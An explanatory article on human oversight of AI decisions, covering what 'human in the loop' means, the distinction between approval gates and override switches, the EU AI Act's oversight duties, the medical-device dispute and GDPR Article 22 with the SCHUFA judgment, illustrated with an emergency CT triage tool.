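# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI decisions: what it requires and whether it assumes an individual overseer

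## What it means to have a human in the loop

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system and intervening in it to reduce the risks of its use. The people who do this must be prepared for the task and in a position to act. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems, which are listed categories of system subject to the Act's strictest duties on design and use. Legislators, companies and many scholars describe this safeguard as keeping "a human in the loop". The two phrases only partly overlap in meaning, and much of the debate about oversight concerns the difference.

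*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses head scans in an emergency department to illustrate a general framework for oversight that grew out of a cross-disciplinary seminar. Doctors send a patient with a head injury for a CT scan, which shows the inside of the skull in slices. An AI tool analyses the images, marks regions that may show bleeding, attaches a probability score and moves suspicious scans up the reading list. An emergency radiologist reads the scan alongside the patient's history, accepts or ignores the tool's flag, and signs a report on which the treating doctors act. Later, a senior radiologist audits a batch of these reports, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the tool's performance has drifted. Among the failures the paper lists, the tool may misread an unusual bleed or a harmless calcification, or do worse on images from a different scanner.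 A missed bleed can delay surgery, and the absence of a flag may reassure a hurried radiologist who would otherwise have looked harder.

Some terms from the AI Act apply to this case. The company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider. The hospital, which uses the tool under its own authority, is the deployer. An overseer is a person assigned to human oversight. To override the tool is to disregard, change or reverse its output in a particular case, as the radiologist does by reporting a normal scan after finding no blood where the tool marked some. Retraining the tool or withdrawing it from use on children is a different kind of intervention because it changes what happens in later cases.

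### Where the phrase comes from

The loop was originally a closed-loop control system in engineering, in which a sensor measures something, a controller works out a correction, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures the result. In *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, written for NASA, Pedelty (1965) sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In Pedelty's account, engineers usually automated a task by building a working system around a person, finding out what the person did, and designing machinery that could replace the person if it was reliable enough. The aircraft autopilot had automated part of the pilot's job by keeping the aeroplane stable, but the pilot still had to look out for other aircraft, bad weather and obstructions. A human in the loop therefore did the part of the job that engineers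 had not yet managed to automate, and the pilot was not there as a safeguard against the autopilot.

Supervisory control changed the person's job. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, including semi-autonomous ones. In Sheridan's definition, quoted in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), supervisors program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs its own control loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) separates two loops a person might be in, the control loop, which normally results in an action, and the information loop, in which a person merely knows what is going on. Someone whose colleagues keep them in the loop about a project receives news but seldom has to act on it. Wilson and colleagues think Endsley and Kiris mainly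 meant the information loop when they wrote in 1995 about the poor performance of people who are "out of the loop".

The best-known definitions of "human in the loop" come from the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts with no human input. The report classes out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, along with on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is too limited to count as oversight.

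In machine learning, the phrase has another meaning: the human in the loop helps a system learn. Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, classify the methods by who controls the learning. The system does in active learning, and a human expert does in machine teaching. Anyone who marks an email as spam is a human in the loop in this sense, as *Society-in-the-Loop* points out. So is a radiologist whose corrections the provider collects to train the next version of its tool. Neither necessarily has any power over the current version's decisions.

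These histories explain why people who use the phrase misunderstand each other. They mean a pilot's skill, an officer's permission or an annotator's labels, and only some of those concern stopping a machine from causing harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the three traditions have now merged in AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. An agent's user has to prevent accidents and authorise important actions, and the user's responses may also become training data.

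Definitions of "in the loop" still conflict. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reserves the term for systems that take no action without a person's approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a category for people "over" the loop, who set objectives and review performance in aggregate. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price define the term much more broadly, counting anyone who takes part in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including people whom others would place "on" the loop.

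Some writers would rather drop the metaphor. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) urges the US Department of Defense to do so, partly because a person's place in relation to the loop depends on which process the loop is taken to cover. DiNapoli gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver who steers and sets the cruise control is in the loop. If the process is managing speed and distance, the same driver only monitors it and is on the loop. Wilson and colleagues object that most decision systems contain no loop. A robot's controller sends instructions back to the parts it controls, but a finished decision does not normally return to all the places its information came from. They worry that the phrase makes a system sound safe while concealing what the person in it does, which they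 call "humanwashing".

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026) keep the familiar words in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* but replace the spatial picture with a causal test. They ask what would happen if the person contributed nothing.

A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process would produce a decision without them, but they can prevent, change or override that decision, or alter the process. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. "Decision" here covers any output, including a score or a recommendation.

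Suppose a radiologist at one hospital acts as a gate, and must sign every CT report before it leaves the department. At a second hospital, an AI tool sends its "no bleeding" results straight to the emergency doctors, while a radiologist acts as a switch, watching the list and able to stop or correct any of them. The two radiologists may use identical screens and be equally busy, but if both step away, reports stop at the first hospital and continue at the second.

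A compulsory sign-off keeps a human in the loop even when it has become routine. A radiologist who approves every report, as everyone expects, may seem to be watching from outside, but no report takes effect until the radiologist signs it.

A veto window looks very similar to an approval requirement. The tool notifies the radiologist that it will release a report in two minutes unless she objects. On a widely used scale of automation, acting only after a person approves is level five, and giving the person a limited time to veto is level six. Baum and Laux argue that this single step hides a change of kind, from gate to switch. If the radiologist is distracted, an approval requirement holds up the report, which may delay treatment, while a veto window lets a wrong report through.

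An overseer may also have no reason to intervene. The radiologist in the second hospital follows the list attentively all morning, finds every result sound and changes nothing. Baum and Laux still place this person on the loop, because the radiologist would have corrected a faulty result, and they think that much of good oversight consists of such watching. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of oversight on its own, since an alert radiologist with an accurate tool and one who is asleep may both have none.

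When the watcher steps in, the two roles look alike. The second hospital could not have produced a corrected report without its radiologist, just as the first could not have produced a signed report without its signatory. The difference is visible only across all the cases, because the process needs a gate every time but needs a switch only for the results that the person changes.

DiNapoli's complaint about the cruise control applies to this test too, and Baum and Laux accept that the answer depends on the process being considered. Their example is a self-driving car whose occupant must confirm each lane change but can leave the route to the car. The occupant is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Similarly, in the first hospital, no report goes out unsigned, but the tool reorders the reading list without anyone's approval, and a radiologist who opens a different scan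 first is correcting a process that would have run anyway. The causal test doesn't determine which process to consider, but it gives a definite answer once someone has chosen one, which the metaphor alone does not. A claim that there is a human in the loop is therefore incomplete unless it names the decision.

### When the correction comes

Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which a person on the loop can act. In the classic case, which they call synchronous, someone watches the system as it operates and can intervene at once to correct it, like the radiologist with the list of outgoing results.

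Periodic review, or asynchronous correction, comes after the decisions have taken effect. The senior radiologist's audit is an example. It may reveal that the tool keeps missing small bleeds in older patients, and the hospital can then change how it uses the tool, but the reports in the audited batch have already guided treatment. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the same category to tutors who read through records of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. A long delay does not by itself make a check periodic review. If a department held its non-urgent reports until a colleague had checked them all in the evening, that colleague could still change each one before anyone relied on it, so Baum and Laux would class the check as a slower form of correction during operation.

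People can also set limits in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory correction. Emergency braking in a car happens too fast for any driver to intervene, but someone can adjust beforehand how readily the brakes respond. Similarly, a hospital's radiology governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. Since every design choice limits what a system will later do, this category could easily include all of engineering. Baum and Laux therefore require that the limits concern a live system in a particular setting, and that people can revise them after reviewing how the system has behaved. A threshold that the provider fixed permanently before selling the tool counts as design because people can't revise it later.

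The timing of human intervention determines who benefits. Only correction during operation can help the patient whose scan is being read, because audits and limits act on the process and so protect later patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same trade-off for managers, who can handle large volumes by reviewing aggregate performance but detect harm to individuals late. However, a radiologist reading one scan at a time is unlikely to notice that the tool has become slightly worse over time.

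### Approval without oversight

Being in the loop doesn't guarantee that a person does the job well. Suppose the tool also drafts the report and puts a button marked "approve" beneath it. Late in a night shift, with the list growing, the radiologist begins to press the button without opening the images. The radiologist is still fully in the loop, because no report can go out until someone presses the button, but nobody is overseeing the tool.

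Baum and Laux can say this without contradiction because they define oversight separately. On their account, a human overseer is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Gaube and colleagues also insist that oversight is deliberate, in that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. Making a process wait for a person does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

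DiNapoli makes the same point about military systems, objecting that a person can count as "in the loop" without meeting any threshold of quality, or even being awake. One example is the US Army's C-RAM, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time that a former operator described the task as just pressing the button. High volume can have the same effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who confirm so many requests that they stop paying close attention. A gate is especially prone to this because it requires an action in every case, even when there is no problem to find.

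Baum and Laux go further and hold that only a person on the loop exercises oversight, and that acting as a gate is not in itself oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, by contrast, treats approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, even though it tends to decay into rubber-stamping. A radiologist who studies every scan and rejects the tool's mistakes also surely seems to be overseeing the tool. Baum and Laux answer that this radiologist has two roles. The radiologist is a gate as the author of the report, but acts as a switch when checking and overriding the tool's flag, because the flag appears whether or not the radiologist does anything. Similarly, the framework from Gaube and colleagues describes roles, and one person can fill several.

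That seems right, though it makes the dispute partly about words. The claim is useful for deciding what counts as evidence of oversight. A hospital that points to a signature on every report has shown that its process includes an approval step. To show oversight, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires to be effective, it would need to show that the person signing had the training, information, time and authority to disagree.

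Combining the roles also creates a problem, because the radiologist who relies on the tool to get through the list must also distrust it. Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. The problem is worse for hybrid judgments, which the person could not have formed without the system's representations. When nobody else is available to check the tool in real time, as is often the case, Baum and Laux recommend layered oversight, in which other people examine patterns across many cases. For example, a senior radiologist who did not work on the night's reports can more easily notice that the night shift never disagrees with the tool.

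## What EU law requires of overseers

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, whose duties are mostly in *Article 26*, must choose those people and equip them for the job. Neither article puts a duty on individual overseers. A radiologist who could override the CT tool but never checks its output closely enough to do so may be breaking professional rules, but isn't breaking Article 14.

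Both articles assign oversight to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies and public bodies, and both use the plural throughout. Article 14(1) requires that systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons", Article 14(4) concerns the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and Article 26(2) makes deployers assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority". A hospital can therefore share the work among several people. The plural is weak evidence, though, because legal drafters often use it for any number of people, including one, and Recital 73, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, uses "a natural person" at one point. Critics argue that the rules still presuppose a separate individual.

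### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) sets the basic requirement that a system be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the help of suitable interface tools. If the CT tool wrote its findings into the draft report without showing which sentences were its own, a radiologist would struggle to check them, and the provider would probably fail to meet this requirement however careful the hospital was.

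Under Article 14(2), oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. For example, a provider might sell the CT tool only for moving urgent scans up the reading list, but hurried radiologists may come to treat an unflagged scan as clear. The provider could predict this, so it must plan for it even if the instructions forbid it.

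Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the CT example, the provider might build in a warning for scans from scanner models on which nobody has tested the tool, and ask the hospital to compare the tool's flags with the radiologists' final reports each month. Article 14(3) does not favour built-in measures, so a provider could keep its product simple and leave much of the oversight to the deployer through instructions in the manual. Recital 73, however, recommends built-in limits, where appropriate, that the system cannot override, such as a block on processing children's scans.

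Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The CT provider would need to report how often the tool misses different kinds of bleed, and the hospital would need to pass that information to everyone who reads the scans, including a locum covering a single night. A radiologist who knows that the tool is poor at finding thin bleeds along the edge of the brain can look harder there. For monitoring, the provider could supply a running count of disagreements between the tool and the final reports for the clinical safety officer to watch.

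Under point (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, since people can know about a bias and still give in to it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses stronger remedies. Training that exposes people to a system's errors can help them spot such errors later. Making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, although they then like the system less. Another idea is to withhold the output until the person has reached a view. That would be hard to do with the CT tool, because it moves suspicious scans up the list. Even with the marks and the score hidden, a radiologist would know from a scan's place at the top that the tool had found it suspicious.

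Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, under point (c). The CT tool's score is easy to misread. A score of 0.7 might mean that seven in ten such scans contain a bleed, or only that the scan is more suspicious than one scoring 0.6. The provider has to explain which meaning applies, and the radiologist has to remember it when deciding how seriously to take a flag. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) does not mention the system's input, which can matter just as much. If the patient moved during the scan, the radiologist needs to know that the tool analysed a blurred image.

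Point (d) requires that overseers be able, in any particular situation, to decide against using the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The radiologist can report a scan as normal despite a flag, read the list in a different order or correct a result that has already gone out. In Baum and Laux's terms, this power is a switch, not a gate. A hospital where the tool sends its "no bleeding" results straight to the emergency doctors could satisfy point (d) if a radiologist can correct them. Article 14(1) might still rule out the arrangement if the corrections usually came too late to be effective. Article 14 therefore does not require a human in the loop for most high-risk systems.

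The last capacity, in point (e), is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar. The provider of the CT tool must work out what a safe state would be, which is less obvious than for a factory robot. Switching the tool off mid-shift leaves the list in the order the tool gave it, with some scans near the bottom because the tool found nothing in them. A safe stop would presumably restore the order in which the scans arrived, or the order of urgency the referring doctors gave them.

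It is unclear whether each overseer must have all five capacities or whether a group can share them. The plural "natural persons" and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" both leave room for sharing. A hospital could reasonably give the stop button to the safety officer and the monitoring data to the senior radiologist. But the power to override a result helps the patient only if the person reading the scan has it.

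### When two people must check

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, typically without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, for example, two people would each have to confirm the match before a guard could turn the visitor away.

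The Act does put people in the loop here, but the rule is less demanding than it may seem. According to Recital 73, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital also suggests that automatic log entries could be enough to record the two checks. Article 14(5) leaves open what "separately" means, including whether the second person may know the first one's answer. A second check made with that knowledge is likely to be worth much less.

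The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do great harm. When police search recorded material, Article 26(10) still bars them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the search's output.

Nothing comparable applies in medicine. Article 14 does not require a second radiologist to confirm a bleed, or to confirm that there is none.

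### What the hospital must arrange

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For the CT tool, competence presumably means being able to read a head scan without help. Training would cover this particular tool and its known errors. Authority means the radiologist can contradict the tool without first asking a manager.

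Overseers can have the formal authority to override a tool and still be discouraged from doing so. Suppose the hospital asks radiologists for a written explanation each time they disagree with the tool, but not when they agree. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who expect to have to file a report after an override may not override, even when they should. A hospital that wants disagreements on record could avoid the problem by also asking for reasons in a sample of cases where the radiologist agreed.

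"Support" is the vaguest of the four terms and perhaps the most important in practice. The Act doesn't define it, so it could mean a technical helpline, a colleague to consult at night or enough time to look at each scan. If it includes time, Article 26(2) limits how many scans a hospital can expect one radiologist to read in a shift. If it doesn't, the hospital can appoint a skilled, well-trained overseer and then assign so much work that oversight is impossible. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, and a hospital would no doubt cite that to defend its staffing.

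Other parts of Article 26 support oversight across many cases. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

A separate duty on AI literacy applies to all AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, weakened this duty. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26(2) is stricter because it requires overseers to have the competence their role needs.

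### How much oversight is effective

The Act requires effective oversight but defines neither "effective" nor "human oversight". It does not specify what share of the tool's mistakes the radiologists should catch, or how long they should have for each scan. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14(1) as setting a minimum level that oversight must reach, but the Act does not fix the level.

Sterz and colleagues propose a definition based on the aim of reducing risk, in which an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The table applies each condition to the radiologist and gives the closest provisions in the Act. Most of these matches come from Sterz and colleagues.

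| Condition | What it means | How it could fail in the CT example | Closest provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | The radiologist corrects a result after the patient has gone home | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); Article 26(2) |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Nobody has told the radiologist which bleeds the tool misses | Article 14(4)(a) and (c), and partly (b); Article 26(2) |
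| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it through | The radiologist is too tired to concentrate on the images | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), and partly (b) |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests | The radiologist only wants to clear the list | Little direct equivalent |

All four conditions are necessary. A radiologist who fully understands the tool and can always override it will still miss bleeds if she can't stay awake. Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so in their view an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

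Sterz and colleagues match self-control to the powers to override and stop, which seems generous to the Act. A stop button lets a person intervene but doesn't keep them alert. Sterz and colleagues count exhaustion among the things that undermine self-control, yet none of the five capacities concerns fatigue, boredom or workload. The word "support" in Article 26(2) is a more plausible basis for requiring overseers' employers to address these problems, if regulators and courts choose to read it that way.

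The gap over intentions is easier to defend, since the law can hardly order radiologists to care. Sterz and colleagues note that the Act regulates actions, and that its heavy penalties give organisations a reason to comply. But a hospital influences what its staff want. Paying radiologists for each report they sign, for example, gives them a reason not to linger over doubtful scans. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in recruitment, where a manager who must invite only the best candidates is also supposed to correct the system's unfairness. Article 14 does not forbid combining such roles, so the same radiologist can use the CT tool and oversee it.

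Sterz and colleagues also criticize Article 14(4) as a loose collection of items. The stop button is highly specific, while the duty to enable a proper understanding of the system's limits is very vague. Automation bias is the only psychological problem listed, although exhaustion and other biases also matter. Their own definition is more orderly but, as they admit, still somewhat vague. It uses words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" and doesn't specify how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. They regard this flexibility as a strength because overseers need different knowledge and powers in different settings. That is fair, but a hospital couldn't use either Article 14(4) or their definition to determine whether eight minutes per scan is enough.

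Technical standards, written by European standards bodies, are supposed to fill in some of the detail. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues said work on the standards was at an early stage. In July 2026, the European Union was still citing their late arrival as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. It also made the Commission responsible for requesting further standards that cover the AI Act and product-safety laws together, and for publishing guidelines by August 2027 on how providers can comply with both.

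Even with a finished standard, a court may have to decide whether a particular arrangement was effective, because the presumption of conformity can be wrong. Sterz and colleagues fear that Article 14 gives the standards bodies so little guidance that they could write standards that courts reject.

### When the duties begin

As of early December 2026, hospitals do not yet have to comply with Article 26(2), nor providers with Article 14. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July.

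The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses including recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The CT tool belongs in this later group if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess, as diagnostic software of its kind usually is.

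Annex III lists one clearly medical use, the triage of emergency patients, alongside the assessment of emergency calls and the dispatch of ambulances. A system that ranks patients as they arrive at an emergency department is a straightforward example. The CT tool is harder to classify. It orders emergency patients' scans by urgency, and a lawyer could argue that this is triage too. If a system falls into both groups, the Omnibus directs the provider to the assessment procedure in the product legislation.

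Many tools will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a CT tool in 2029 that lacks the features Article 14 requires. Providers often update AI tools, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities also have a final deadline, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives as 2 August 2030. This deadline could matter to publicly run hospitals, if they count as public authorities.

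### The dispute over medical devices

The oversight duties in their present form may never apply to medical devices. Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product-safety laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to products under the Section A laws, alongside those laws, but almost none of the Act applies directly to products under the Section B laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the few provisions that still apply to Section B products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the product laws instead.

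Medical devices are currently in Section A. A Commission proposal published on 16 December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would move them to Section B as part of a wider reform of the EU regulations on medical devices and laboratory diagnostic tests (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The European Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*). It largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a final text.

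The main arguments date from an earlier round of the same dispute, in March 2026, when Parliament wanted to use the Omnibus to move medical devices to Section B. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, by the academics Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu, urged it not to. They argued that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that go with it, because the replacement rules would depend on later legislation and standards with no guaranteed date or scope. Their other main objection was that, without the AI Act's duties on deployers, nothing comparable would oblige hospitals to monitor their tools or train their staff. Device law deals mainly with manufacturers, whereas many of the risks of medical AI arise when clinicians use it.

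MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, took the opposite view. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026) argued on its behalf that human oversight and the other safeguards would remain intact, and that only the route for checking them would change. The expert bodies that already assess devices would also assess the AI requirements. Olbrechts argued, for example, that a company making software to detect cancer in tissue samples already has to demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety throughout the product's life, so a second procedure for the AI component would add work without making patients safer. Olbrechts accepted that there could be a period when neither set of rules clearly applied, and called on the Commission to write specific AI requirements into device law quickly, with clear dates.

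The final Omnibus did not adopt Parliament's plan. It left medical devices in Section A and moved only machinery to Section B. Its treatment of machinery is the best available evidence on who was right. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also lists several other articles whose content must carry over, on matters such as quality management and the reporting of serious incidents, but the list does not include Article 26.

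If medical devices followed the same path, MedTech Europe would probably be right about the CT tool, because the provider would still have to build in the means of oversight, provided the new rules arrived on time. Health Action International would be right about the hospital, whose duty to appoint competent overseers and support them would disappear from EU AI law unless legislators included it elsewhere. That would be a serious loss, since a well-designed override is of little use on a ward where nobody has the time or training to use it. The argument about delay is weaker than it was in March, because the AI Act's own duties on devices now start only in August 2028.

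The Commission could also limit how Article 14 applies to medical devices while they remain in Section A. The Omnibus requires it to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where product law already gives equivalent or better protection, so that particular requirements of the AI Act need not apply in full. These rules cannot limit Article 26, so the hospital's duties under that article would stay the same.

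### What patients can find out

Patients have fewer rights under the AI Act when the system is a medical device. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Both articles apply only to systems in Annex III. A rejected job applicant can therefore learn that an AI system was involved and ask what part it played, but a patient whose bleed the CT tool missed has neither right under the Act unless the tool also counts as emergency triage.

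Radiologists may have a stronger claim to information than the patient. Article 26(7) requires employers to notify workers and their representatives before subjecting them to any high-risk system in the workplace, with no exception for medical devices. The patient would have to rely on medical or data protection law, where Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

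## When a decision counts as made by a human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Regulators and courts therefore need to tell when a person has contributed enough for a decision to count as human. They usually look for meaningful involvement, which is human participation with enough authority, information and attention that the decision does not count as purely automated. A radiologist who approves reports all night without opening the images is in the loop but probably not meaningfully involved.

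Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Article 22(2) allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

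Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) entitles the person affected to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require the organisation to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". All these protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a human took a real part in the decision beforehand, Article 22 does not apply, so the person affected cannot use it to demand human intervention afterwards.

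### How much involvement is enough

The EU's data protection regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which a single click by a person would be enough to avoid the rule. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, they wrote that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply machine-generated profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

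The guidelines do not specify how long a review should take or how often to expect a competent reviewer to disagree. They also do not bind the courts. The leading judgment on Article 22 did not settle the matter because it was decided on a different part of the article.

### When a score is the decision

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA compares a person with others who have similar characteristics and calculates a score for the probability that the person will repay. OQ asked to see her data and to have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her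 complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU applied the three conditions in Article 22(1) of the GDPR and held that producing a credit score is itself automated decision-making if a lender relies heavily on the score.

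1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but the preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the judges considered the concept broad enough to cover a calculated probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, so the judges treated this condition as met.
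3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and that a poor one leads to refusal in almost all cases. That was enough.

The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation and avoid Article 22. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score works. To close this gap, the judges held that producing such a score is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies. They added that the prohibition applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

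The judgment placed the decision at an earlier point, when the score was produced and no bank employee was present. It did not establish what an employee would have to do for a refusal to count as human. In the terms of Baum and Laux's causal test, no person was in the loop of the score, though one may well have been in the loop of the loan decision.

How far the reasoning extends depends on evidence about the people who use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, noted that it was unclear whether a score is a decision, and that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Without a similar finding, a company could argue that its customers treat the score as one factor among many. Frequent agreement between the customers' decisions and the score would not by itself disprove this, because careful customers would rarely disagree with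 an accurate system. The test is whether they would have decided differently if the score had been different.

### The pending EU amendments

As of early December 2026, Article 22 is unchanged. The Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on data, which is separate from the AI omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties. The proposal rewrote the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may make decisions by automated means alone. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

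The member states' governments appear to have agreed with the objection. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that seemed to drop the restructuring. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency's explanatory note from April, describes a second draft that keeps the prohibition but relaxes the contract exception, so that a company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

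The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks on a final text must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Both the Commission's proposal and the April draft keep the word "solely", so neither would settle what counts as meaningful involvement. The relaxed contract exception might reduce the temptation to pretend that a person is involved, because a lender, for example, could automate openly. Hospitals would gain little from it, because a contract alone does not permit automated decisions based on health data.

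### Tests in the UK and California

The United Kingdom and California have written tests of human involvement into law.

| | EU | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the test | Regulators' guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018 | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22 | Regulations on automated decision-making technology, approved in September 2025 |
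| Start date | GDPR in application since May 2018 | February 2026 | Regulations in force since January 2026; businesses must comply with these duties from January 2027 |
| What the test requires | Authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all relevant data | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Knowing how to interpret and use the output, analysing it with other relevant information, and having authority to make or change the decision |
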